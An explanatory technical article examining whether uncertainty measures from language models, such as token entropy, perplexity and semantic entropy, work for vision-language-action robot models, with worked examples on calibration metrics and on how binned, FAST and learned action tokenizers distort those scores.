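# Do Uncertainty Metrics from Language Models Work on Robot Foundation Models?

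## What do uncertainty metrics measure in a language model, and how does a robot model produce actions?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on broad data, that controls robots across many tasks. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the corn in the pot", and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually build a VLA by extending a pretrained language model to handle images and then training it to output actions (Zollo and Zemel, 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*).

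VLAs still fail often. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting such failures, reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones. A robot with a reliable measure of its uncertainty could stop, back up or call a person before it fails.

Researchers who work on language models have faced the same need for longer, and they have methods that take little computation. A language model computes a probability for every word fragment that it might output next, and summaries of those probabilities, such as entropy and perplexity, serve as measures of uncertainty. Many VLAs output actions in the same way, so the same measures are available on a robot with almost no extra computation. How useful they are there may depend on whether they are used to tell failed runs from successful ones, estimate the chance of success, or detect situations that the model has not learned.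 A score can work well for one of these uses and badly for another.

### Token probabilities, entropy and perplexity

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Before each token the network outputs one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

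$$p_i(v) = \frac{e^{z_i(v)}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_i(u)}}.$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$ at position $i$, given the input and the tokens it has already generated.

If the model then outputs token $x_i$, the selected-token probability is $p_i(x_i)$. The negative log-probability, $-\ln p_i(x_i)$, gives the same information on another scale. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

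Both numbers ignore where the rest of the probability went. Token entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p_i(v)\,\ln p_i(v).$$

If the selected token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.65, although the selected token's probability is still 0.5. Entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to $\ln |V|$, when every token is equally likely.

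An answer usually has many tokens, so a score for the whole answer needs some way to combine them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability over the $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(x_i)\right).$$

For a four-token output with selected-token probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, the negative log-probabilities are 0.105, 0.223, 0.693 and 0.051. Their mean is 0.268, and the perplexity is $e^{0.268} = 1.31$. A model that chose among $k$ equally likely tokens at every position would have a perplexity of exactly $k$, so 1.31 is a low reading, not far above the floor of 1. (The logarithm and the exponential have to share a base. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, a study of when a robot should ask for help, print the formula with a natural exponential and a base-2 logarithm, which would turn the same four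 probabilities into 1.47.)

The single token at 0.5 contributes about two thirds of the total in this example. It would have much less effect in a longer output. Among 99 tokens at 0.95 each, it raises the perplexity only from 1.053 to 1.059. This matters wherever one bad choice can ruin an otherwise routine sequence. An alternative is to use the score of the most uncertain token instead of the average, and *SAFE* tries both on robots.

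These quantities describe how a trained network spreads probability over its next outputs, not whether those outputs are true. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will output it with high probability, low entropy and a perplexity close to 1.

### Semantic entropy

Token scores also react to wording. If a model hesitates between "TV" and "television", the selected-token probability falls, although the answer is the same either way. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar published in 2023, deals with this by moving from tokens to meanings. The procedure has three stages: sample several answers to the same question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the entropy over the groups,

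$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of probability that falls on group $c$. In the version that Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, test, a second, smaller language model does the grouping. Engineers trained that model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The likelihoods of the sampled answers then give each group its weight.

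Suppose a language model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, in different phrasings, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Counting every answer equally, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, even in different phrasings, the entropy would be 0.

Semantic entropy takes much more computation than perplexity. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed both kinds of score on a set of factual questions. Perplexity added less than 0.05% to the models' answering time, while semantic entropy, with five extra samples per question, added between 248% and 324%. A person waiting for a chat reply may tolerate that delay, but it is a more serious problem for a robot arm in motion.

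### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety or noise in the data, so more data does not remove it. Suitable data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives examples of both using questions to a language model. "Who won the championship in 2024?" produces aleatoric uncertainty because it does not specify which championship, and even a model with perfect information could not give a single correct answer. A precise question about an obscure or very recent fact produces epistemic uncertainty if the fact was not in the training data.

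The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More training helps when the model has a gap in its learning, but it doesn't clarify a vague request, so it makes sense to ask what the person meant. Detecting situations that a model has not learned therefore requires an epistemic score, since a score that also rises with harmless variety will produce false alarms.

The division of uncertainty into irreducible noise and gaps in knowledge fits language imperfectly. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clarifying question can remove the ambiguity in a request, though such ambiguity is irreducible by the textbook definition. The paper also treats questions with several correct answers as a separate case, which is hardly noise. A model asked for an animal that lives in the desert may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and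 lizards, and so show high entropy without any gap in its knowledge.

Entropy and perplexity cannot tell these situations apart, because a flat distribution looks the same whatever flattened it. The classical way to isolate the epistemic part is to train several models and measure how far their predictions disagree, which multiplies the cost of training. A cheaper proposal works from the logits of a single model. Karli and colleagues take it from a framework called Logits-induced Token Uncertainty and apply it to a robot. It starts from the observation that softmax discards information: adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The framework treats the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ as amounts of evidence and uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. With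 $\alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the two scores are

$$AU = \psi(\alpha_0+1) - \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\psi(\alpha_k+1), \qquad EU = \frac{K}{\alpha_0+K},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. $AU$ stands for aleatoric and $EU$ for epistemic uncertainty.

If two tokens both have logits of 2, each has a probability of 0.5 within the pair. The probabilities are the same if both logits are 20. The aleatoric score changes little between the two cases, from 0.58 to 0.68. The epistemic score drops from 0.33 to 0.05 because it treats logits as evidence, and the second pair has ten times as much.

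One weakness in that reasoning is that the standard training loss for a language model depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it does not directly tie the logits' overall level to how much the model has learned about a situation. The level may still track experience, but this needs to be tested, and labeling the two formulas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" does not establish it.

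### How researchers judge an uncertainty score

Testing any of these scores requires outcomes. These are right or wrong answers for a language model, and for a robot they are rollouts, meaning complete attempts at a task, that a person or program labels as successes or failures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen robot failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. For text, it compares wrong answers with right ones in the same way. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value clearly below 0.5 means that successes tend to get higher uncertainty scores than failures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or replacing perplexity with its logarithm doesn't change it. The same calculation works with other labels, such as familiar and unfamiliar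 scenes.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success rate. In the definition that Zollo and Zemel use, with $C$ for the confidence and $Y = 1$ for success, a calibrated robot satisfies

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \in [0,1],$$

so it should complete 80% of the rollouts for which it reports 80% confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ cases into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

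$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If a robot reports 0.9 confidence before each of 100 rollouts and completes 60, its ECE is 0.3. If it reported 0.6 every time, its ECE would be 0, but the score could not distinguish successes from failures (AUROC 0.5). So good calibration does not imply good ranking, or vice versa. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, depends on both.

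Zollo and Zemel also report a "negative log-likelihood", which is easy to confuse with the negative log-probability of a token. Both involve logarithms, and theirs is an average like the one used to compute perplexity. But unlike a token's negative log-probability, which is calculated without using any outcome, their metric measures how well the confidence in the whole task predicted whether the task succeeded.

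An uncertainty score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set one so that a chosen error rate holds on new data of the same kind. In the simplest form, a researcher who accepts false alarms on 10% of successful rollouts collects 99 successful ones, sorts their uncertainty scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 90th. The score of a new successful rollout will then exceed the threshold at most 10% of the time. *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the rollout, since normal scores early in a task may differ from normal scores near its end.

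Calibrating on successful rollouts guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures. Even a score that can't distinguish failures from successes can satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee also requires the new rollouts to be exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. Rollouts in an unfamiliar kitchen don't meet that condition.

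### How well the scores work on text

Cao and colleagues provide a useful baseline for robot versions of these scores. They had six open language models, from Llama-2 7B to Qwen2.5 14B, answer thousands of short factual questions, used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers, and computed the AUROC of fifteen uncertainty scores. Ou and colleagues ran a broader comparison on smaller models that included arithmetic and programming problems as well as factual questions.

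| Task | Source and models | Perplexity, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | Cao and colleagues, six models | 0.856–0.888 | 0.823–0.844 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | Cao and colleagues, six models | 0.697–0.760 | 0.743–0.811 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | Cao and colleagues, six models | 0.651–0.724 | 0.701–0.728 |
| TriviaQA | Ou and colleagues, four models | 0.606–0.821 | 0.699–0.814 |
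| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Ou and colleagues, four models | 0.387–0.613 | 0.459–0.604 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | Ou and colleagues, three models | 0.520–0.638 | 0.471–0.531 |

*Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value among open models. The four models are Qwen3 1.7B and 4B and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B; the HumanEval row leaves out the last of these.*

On short factual questions, perplexity is informative. In the larger models, it even beats semantic entropy on TriviaQA with a tiny fraction of the compute, though semantic entropy does better on the other two question sets. The scores depend heavily on the model. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity scores only 0.61, while semantic entropy scores 0.81. A fair standard for a transferred metric is therefore around 0.65 to 0.9, and only for outputs as short as a name or a date.

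The arithmetic and programming rows look much worse. They call for some caution because Ou and colleagues made the models answer without showing their working, the small models got most of the arithmetic wrong, and the margins of error run to several points. Even so, perplexity scores below 0.5 on GSM8K for both Qwen models, which means right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. These results give no reason to expect that a token score that works for trivia will also work for a task where many small decisions have to fit together.

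Calibration is poor even where the ranking is good. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.82, but when Ou and colleagues converted it into a stated confidence, that confidence had an ECE of 60%.

The same problem occurs with long outputs. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on competition-style mathematics, with the reasoning written out. One of its baselines is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity and would be 0.76 for the four-token example above. When this was treated as the probability that the answer was correct, it was off by 39.3 percentage points on average. The average error was 42.4 points for the plain mean of the token probabilities and 32.7 points for a confidence score derived from entropy.

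One reason is that most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain given the previous ones, so the average stays high whether or not the argument is sound. Li and colleagues also tested an existing method that multiplies the probabilities of a few tokens relevant to the answer. They kept the same tokens but replaced their probabilities with a constant, and calibration generally improved. The method's benefit apparently came mostly from how many tokens it picked. Li and colleagues' own score counts the positions where two models strongly disagree about the next token, without using the probability of the selected token at any position, and it lowers the average error to 13.0 points.

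Differences in wording, the problem that motivated semantic entropy, make uncertainty scores modestly less accurate, and this can be fixed. Cao and colleagues add up the probabilities of tokens with similar meaning before they score an answer. This raises the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.731 to 0.767 for Llama-2 7B, and from 0.770 to 0.827 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Questions with several right answers are a bigger problem for uncertainty metrics, and grouping answers by meaning doesn't solve it, because the right answers differ in meaning. Goloburda and colleagues isolated the effect with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set contains a precise question with one answer, a version with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and a version too vague to answer. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers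 improve when the most uncertain ones are discarded, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and ideal rejection scores 1.

Averaged over five models, perplexity scored 0.556 on the precise questions and 0.372 on those with several acceptable answers. Mean token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405, and semantic entropy from 0.589 to 0.429. Mixing vague questions in with the precise ones also lowered all three scores, to between 0.415 and 0.445. The score for confidence the model stated in words fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262 when several answers were acceptable, and all sixteen scores in the comparison got worse.

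This result matters for robots because a robot can usually carry out an instruction in more than one way. An arm that can reach for a mug from the left or the right is like a model asked to name one of two factions.

### From camera image to movement

A VLA acts in a loop, and Karli and colleagues describe one step of it for π0-FAST, the model they study. At step $t$, the model receives an observation consisting of the instruction, one or more colour camera images, and the robot's current state, such as its joint positions. The network processes these together and produces a sequence of action tokens, discrete symbols that a decoder turns into part of a movement. For each token, the model computes a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, conditioned on the observation and the previous action tokens, as a language model does for text. It always selects the most probable token,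 so the selected-token probability is the largest in the distribution.

A decoder then converts the finished token sequence into an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted in one inference step. *SAFE* writes the chunk as $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$, with one action for each of the next $H$ timesteps. Each action $a_t$ sets a value for every degree of freedom, meaning a controlled dimension such as vertical motion, wrist pitch or gripper opening. The robot carries out the first $H' \le H$ actions, the cameras record the new scene, and the model predicts a new chunk. A rollout repeats this cycle until the robot completes the task or fails.

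The uncertainty scores are computed after the model produces logits and before the decoder runs. At that point, a robot model provides the same inputs as a language model (a vocabulary, logits, a probability for each candidate and a selected token), so the formulas apply unchanged. Karli and colleagues record four scores for every action token: entropy, negative log-probability and the two Dirichlet scores.

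That applies only to models that output tokens, such as OpenVLA and π0-FAST. OpenVLA uses one token for each degree of freedom, while π0-FAST compresses a whole chunk of actions into a variable number of tokens, none of which corresponds to a single action.

The other output family generates movements as continuous numbers. The example here is π0, a close relative of π0-FAST that uses flow matching. It starts with a chunk of random values and shifts them in small steps along a learned velocity field, which the network computes from the observation, until they form a usable movement. Because π0 never assigns probabilities to a list of candidate tokens, token entropy, selected-token probability and perplexity are undefined for it, and any measure of uncertainty has to come from somewhere else in the model.

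Even for token-based models, researchers have to choose how to combine many token probabilities into one score. A rollout has a sequence of tokens at each of many steps but only one label at the end, whereas a text answer has one sequence and one label. Zollo and Zemel average the selected-token probabilities within a step and then mostly use the value from before the first movement, because a warning is most useful before the robot has touched anything. They mention the mean, minimum and maximum over the whole rollout as alternatives. Two experiments that report "token confidence" on the same robot model may therefore have measured it at different times.

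Much of the testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulated robot-manipulation benchmark. Its suites are Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10. LIBERO-10 consists of ten long-horizon tasks with varied objects, layouts and instructions, and *SAFE* describes it as the hardest suite. A simulator makes it practical to run enough rollouts for a stable AUROC, and Karli and colleagues generated 500 in LIBERO.

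The robot models in these tests have usually had extra training on LIBERO itself. In *SAFE*, for instance, three of the ten tasks are called "unseen" because the failure detector was not trained on them, but the robot models' developers had already fine-tuned those models on the benchmark.

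## Why are robot action tokens harder to interpret than words?

A word means much the same thing whichever language model outputs it, but the meaning of an action token depends on the decoder that turns it into movement, and decoders work in very different ways. The same entropy of 0.69 can therefore reflect uncertainty about a fraction of a millimetre in one case and about whether to close the gripper in another.

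Engineers make action tokens by dividing the range of each degree of freedom into bins, compressing a whole action chunk, or training a network to learn a code from data.

### Bins: one token for each degree of freedom

OpenVLA has the simplest tokenizer. Each action has seven degrees of freedom: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes how the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each degree of freedom's values in the training data into 256 bins of equal width. The bin number is the token. Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, reserves only 100 places for new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary.

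Each token sets one degree of freedom at one time step, to within 1/256 of its usual range. The physical size of this interval, called a bin, depends on the degree of freedom and the training data. If sideways motion usually ranges from 2 cm left to 2 cm right per step, a bin is about 0.16 mm wide.

Training may also affect how confident the model looks. OpenVLA's developers found that the robot's performance kept improving until the model chose the right token more than 95% of the time on its training data. This took 27 passes through the data, whereas language models usually make one or two. A neighbouring bin counts as a wrong token, although it would move the arm almost identically. So training pushes the model to put nearly all its probability on the exact bin the demonstrator happened to use.

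### Entropy ignores distance

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which bins they belong to, so it cannot measure how far apart the candidate movements are. The table shows this for one degree of freedom with a range of −1 to 1, divided into 256 bins that are each 0.0078 wide.

| Distribution over the bins | Selected-token probability | Entropy (nats) | Standard deviation of the movement |
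| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split between two adjacent bins | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.004 |
| Even split between the two end bins | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.996 |
| Even spread over eight adjacent bins | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.018 |
| Even spread over all 256 bins | 0.004 | 5.545 | 0.577 |

*The standard deviation treats each bin as its centre value.*

On the 4 cm range from above, adjacent bins represent movements 0.16 mm apart, while the end bins represent 2 cm left and 2 cm right. The split between adjacent bins and the split between the end bins still have the same entropy and selected-token probability. The spread over eight adjacent bins has three times the entropy of either split, but it covers only 1.25 mm of motion, about 3% of the range.

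Averaging entropy over an action's tokens can make this worse. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two adjacent bins for each of the seven tokens. The mean entropy is 0.693, but the arm will do practically the same thing whichever bins the model picks. Now suppose the model puts all its probability on one bin for each of six tokens, and splits it evenly between the first and last bins for the seventh. The mean entropy is then only 0.099. If the seventh token controls the gripper, whose command in LIBERO is either open or closed, the robot could drop the object even though this action has a much lower mean entropy.

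Using the standard deviation instead of entropy would fix this example but not the general problem. When an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, the standard deviation of its predicted actions is also large, even though both routes may be fine and the robot will take one of them rather than their average.

A token's entropy also depends on where it comes in the sequence. *OAT* (2026), which proposes a different tokenizer, notes that binned tokens list the dimensions and timesteps one after another. Suppose the arm can pass on the left with its wrist turned one way or on the right with its wrist turned the other way, with equal probability. If the token for sideways motion comes first, it has an entropy of 0.693, and the wrist token has an entropy near 0 because the model computes its probabilities after the side is fixed. If the order is reversed, the wrist token has the entropy of 0.693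 instead. High entropy on one degree of freedom therefore does not show that the model is uncertain about that degree of freedom in particular.

### Entropy depends on the width of the bins

Suppose a model's beliefs about one degree of freedom follow a smooth probability density $f(x)$. With bins of width $\Delta$, the bin at $x_k$ has a probability of about $f(x_k)\Delta$. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

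$$H_\Delta \approx -\sum_k f(x_k)\,\Delta\,\ln\bigl(f(x_k)\,\Delta\bigr) \approx -\int f(x)\ln f(x)\,dx \;-\; \ln\Delta.$$

The integral reflects the model's beliefs, but the term $-\ln\Delta$ depends only on the tokenizer's bin width, and halving that width raises the term by $\ln 2 = 0.693$. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the range from −1 to 1, the entropy is 3.28 with 256 bins, 3.97 with 512 and 4.66 with 1,024, even though the robot's policy is the same. Tokenizers do differ in bin count. For example, *TokenPB* (2026) describes the binning method with 512 bins instead of 256.

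Dividing entropy by its maximum possible value is a common way to make scores comparable, but it reduces the difference without eliminating it. The entropy of the normal distribution above is 59% of the maximum with 256 bins and 64% with 512.

OpenVLA divides each degree of freedom's own range into bins, so the same effect occurs within a single model. If one direction usually ranges over 4 cm and another over 8 cm, an equal spread in millimetres produces 0.693 nats more entropy in the first. Retraining on a dataset with smaller movements would similarly raise the entropy for a given spread.

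Adding a constant to every uncertainty score doesn't change the ranking of rollouts from one model with one tokenizer. But a fixed threshold on that score is meaningful only for the tokenizer it came from.

The approximation also fails when the model's predicted distribution is narrower than a bin. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0005 has an entropy of practically 0 when centred in the middle of a bin, but 0.693 when centred on the border between two bins, as high as for an even split between far left and far right. This difference can change the order of the scores, because the centre shifts relative to the borders as the arm moves. *ActionCodec* (2026), a study of what makes a good action tokenizer, treats the general form of the problem as a separate kind of entropy, which arises when a tiny disturbance of the action changes its tokens.

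### FAST: tokens built from frequencies

Binning produces many tokens when a model predicts a whole chunk of actions, since every degree of freedom needs a token at every timestep. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a smooth movement changes less between timesteps as the robot's control rate increases, so the new information in each token approaches zero. A model can then achieve low loss by copying the most recent token.

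They demonstrated this with a small model that had to predict a smooth curve through four given points, using 256 bins. They kept the curves the same but varied the number of sampled points from 25 to 800. The prediction error rose steeply with the number of points, until the model repeated its first value. Perplexity rises and falls with the token loss. Because adjacent tokens are so alike, a binned model can have low perplexity on its training data and still predict poor movements.

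FAST removes the repetition by compressing the chunk first. It scales each degree of freedom to the range from −1 to 1 and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves. For a chunk of $T$ actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, the weight of wave $u$ is

$$c_u = \sqrt{\frac{2}{T}}\;\beta_u \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_t \cos\frac{\pi(2t+1)u}{2T}, \qquad \beta_0 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\quad \beta_u = 1 \text{ for } u \ge 1.$$

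The first weight, $c_0$, is proportional to the average of the actions. Later weights describe faster and faster changes. FAST multiplies the weights by a constant, usually 10, and rounds the results to whole numbers.

Suppose one degree of freedom takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The four weights are 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02, which become the integers 5, −2, 0 and 0 when multiplied by 10 and rounded. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, which differ slightly from the original values because of the rounding.

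Each of these integers affects all four actions. Changing the 5 to a 6 raises every action by 0.05, while changing the final 0 to a 1 shifts them by +0.03, −0.07, +0.07 and −0.03. If each action is a displacement, the first change moves the arm's final position by 0.2 and the second doesn't move it at all. Even if FAST used these integers directly as tokens, changes to two tokens with equal entropy could affect the arm's motion very differently.

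FAST then arranges the integers in a single list, with the slowest wave of every degree of freedom first, then the next slowest, and so on. Byte-pair encoding, the method many language models use to build word pieces, merges combinations of integers that often occur together. A resulting token can represent the average motion in several degrees of freedom at once, or a long run of zeros.

A token's physical meaning therefore depends on the tokens before it. With binning, the third token always controls the same degree of freedom, but in FAST it starts wherever the first two stopped, and those two may have covered two integers or twenty. If the model picks a token that is too long, everything after it shifts to other waves and degrees of freedom. Sometimes the tokens cover the wrong total number of integers, so they can't be decoded into a complete chunk. *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and colleagues,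 2026) discards such outputs and runs the model again on the next camera image, though it reports that this is rare.

### Why averages over FAST tokens can mislead

The number of tokens in a FAST chunk depends on how well the movement compresses. Pertsch and colleagues compared the average counts for one second of motion in four datasets:

| Dataset | Degrees of freedom | Actions per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
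| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

With binning, the robot and its control rate determine the number of tokens per action chunk. With FAST, that number also varies between chunks in a single rollout, which affects any score that combines tokens.

Suppose two chunks, one with 20 tokens and the other with 40, each contain a single uncertain token with probability 0.5, while all their other tokens have probability 0.98. The perplexity is 1.055 for the shorter chunk and 1.038 for the longer one, so the shorter chunk looks more uncertain. Adding up the negative log-probabilities instead gives 1.08 and 1.48, which makes the longer chunk look more uncertain. If jerky corrections take more tokens than smooth reaching, as one would expect from how the compression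 works, then part of any difference between troubled and untroubled rollouts will reflect chunk length. Whether greater length raises or lowers the measured uncertainty will depend on whether the researcher adds or averages.

Compression also lets several token sequences decode to exactly the same movement. If the vocabulary contains separate tokens for 5, −2 and 0, plus merged tokens for "5, −2" and "0, 0", then the list 5, −2, 0, 0 can be written as two, three or four tokens. The tokenizer always picks the same one of these sequences when it prepares the training data.

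Shirai and colleagues tested how strongly a model depends on the choice of spelling. Using 100 LIBERO demonstrations that the model had not trained on, they measured its loss on the usual spelling of each action chunk and on 63 alternatives. After ordinary training, the loss on the alternatives was consistently much higher, even though they encoded identical movements. The probability of a token sequence therefore depends partly on its spelling. The same is true of words such as "TV" and "television", but establishing that two action sequences are equivalent doesn't require a second language model, because decoding them is enough to establish it exactly.

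The paper's method, TOAST, trains the model on randomly chosen spellings, which reduces the gap in loss to nearly zero. It also improves robot performance when data is scarce. The success rate rose from 36.0% to 42.8% with one sixteenth of the LIBERO training data, and from 35.0% to 50.8% on four real tasks.

A model trained with TOAST should have some token entropy even when it assigns nearly all its probability to one movement, because training teaches it to spread that probability over several spellings. Better learning can offset this. On the usual spelling of unfamiliar demonstrations, TOAST had a lower loss than ordinary training, 1.146 against 1.252 with an eighth of the data. But the two effects need not cancel, so comparing the two models' entropies would not show which is more certain of its movements.

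### The same movements, different entropy

*ActionCodec* puts the tokenizer's influence into an equation. If $z$ is the token sequence for the demonstrated action, $o$ is the observation, $q$ is the true distribution of such sequences and $\pi$ is the model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \pi(z \mid o)\bigr] = H_q(z \mid o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q \,\|\, \pi\bigr).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the true distribution, and more training can reduce it. The term before it is the entropy of the training targets. Even a perfect model would have this entropy, which depends on the tokenizer and how varied the demonstrations are.

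Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, measured how much the choice of tokenizer can affect token statistics. They encoded the same LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations with two methods, each using 14 tokens per chunk of 16 actions and a vocabulary of 256. One was the cosine transform from FAST, without the byte-pair step. The other was principal component analysis (PCA), which derives its patterns from the data and can mix several degrees of freedom in one token. Token entropy was 5.92 bits with the cosine transform and 6.67 bits with PCA, a difference of 0.75 bits (about 0.52 nats). Perplexity estimated from single-token frequencies was 92 with the cosine transform and 106 with PCA.

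These figures describe how varied the tokens in the dataset are, not how confident a robot model is. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on each version, the loss per token differed much less (3.42 versus 3.51 nats on one task). The robots succeeded in 86.2% and 83.2% of rollouts on average, and the encoding with the lower average did better in one of three training runs. So the two encodings had noticeably different token statistics but produced robots of similar quality. These results don't show whether tokenizers also differ in calibration.

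### Learned codes

Other tokenizers use a code learned by a neural network. *UniVLA* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learns its code from video, including video of people, which contains no robot commands. An encoder network takes two frames about one second apart and compresses the change between them into four tokens, each from a codebook of 16. Another network has to predict the visual features of the later frame from the earlier frame and the four tokens, so the tokens must contain the information about what changed. *UniVLA* also trains a separate set of codes to capture irrelevant changes, such as camera shake, so that the main set can encode changes relevant to the task.

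The robot model then learns to predict the four tokens from the current image and the instruction. A small decoder combines these tokens with image features and outputs a chunk of 12 actions. Four tokens from a codebook of 16 allow 65,536 combinations, whereas OpenVLA's seven tokens allow about 7 × 10¹⁶.

A UniVLA token stands for part of a visible change over the next second, and the exact movement it produces depends on the scene. Bu and colleagues found the same token assigned to image pairs from different robots picking things up. Entropy over these tokens is closer to uncertainty about words than entropy over bins is, because it measures how far the model has settled on a kind of change, such as picking up or moving left.

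UniVLA's token scores don't capture uncertainty about the precise movement, such as exactly where to close the gripper, because its decoder outputs plain numbers without probabilities. The model could assign probabilities near 1 to all four tokens while the decoder places the gripper a centimetre beside the handle.

Codebook numbers also have no natural order. Code 3 need not resemble code 4 any more than code 12, whereas bin 100 is always closer to bin 101 than to bin 200. The effect of a wrong token depends on the decoder. When Yang and colleagues shifted single tokens by four places, the decoded chunk moved 28% further with a neural decoder than with the cosine transform or PCA, although the neural decoder reproduced the original actions most accurately.

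In *ActionPiece*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to build physical distance into the code by training the tokenizer to give similar movements similar probabilities over the codebook and different movements different ones. With the same robot model, this raised success by 1.1 percentage points on LIBERO and 4.5 points on a version with unfamiliar changes, compared with the best alternative tokenizer. Such a code might also make uncertainty scores easier to interpret, but ordinary entropy computed over the finished tokens would still ignore the distances.

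### When do two actions have the same meaning?

A robot version of semantic entropy would have to group actions instead of answers, and one obvious way is to use physical distance. Lian and colleagues define the distance between two end-effector commands, with position $p$, rotation $R$ and gripper state $g$, as

$$\delta = \alpha_p\left\|\frac{p-p'}{s_p}\right\|^2 + \alpha_R\left(\frac{d(R,R')}{s_R}\right)^2 + \alpha_g\,|g-g'|^2,$$

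where $d(R,R')$ is the smallest angle that turns one orientation into the other. The scales $s$ come from the training data, and the weights $\alpha$ are fixed for each type of robot. Someone has to decide how many degrees of rotation count as much as a centimetre of motion, and the right answer is different for pouring water and for pressing a button.

Even with good weights, distance is a poor guide to whether two actions will have the same result. Suppose a gripper that opens to 8 cm has to grasp a mug 7 cm wide, so it must be within 0.5 cm of the centre. An offset of 0.4 cm works, but an offset of 0.6 cm hits the rim, even though they differ by only 0.2 cm. The gripper can also succeed by approaching the mug from the left or from the right, and those movements are many centimetres apart. Grouping actions by distance would put the 0.4 cm and 0.6 cm offsets together and separate the two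 successful approaches.

Precision errors of this kind occur on real robots. In the TOAST experiments, models trained in the ordinary way often failed at steps such as grasping the rim of a plate or reaching a drawer handle accurately, and these errors often led directly to task failure.

Sentences can also differ by one word and mean opposite things, but a language model is fairly good at detecting this. For the mug, a judge would need the exact positions of the mug and the gripper, and perhaps the friction between them. An action that is right in one scene could also be wrong if the mug were a centimetre further away, so the judge would have to regroup the actions at every step.

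Grouping actions by small differences also has a logical problem, because near-equality lacks the transitivity that sameness of meaning should have. If an offset of 0.0 cm counts as the same as 0.1 cm, and 0.1 cm as the same as 0.2 cm, then a chain of harmless steps leads from a perfect grasp to a collision, and the two would count as the same action.

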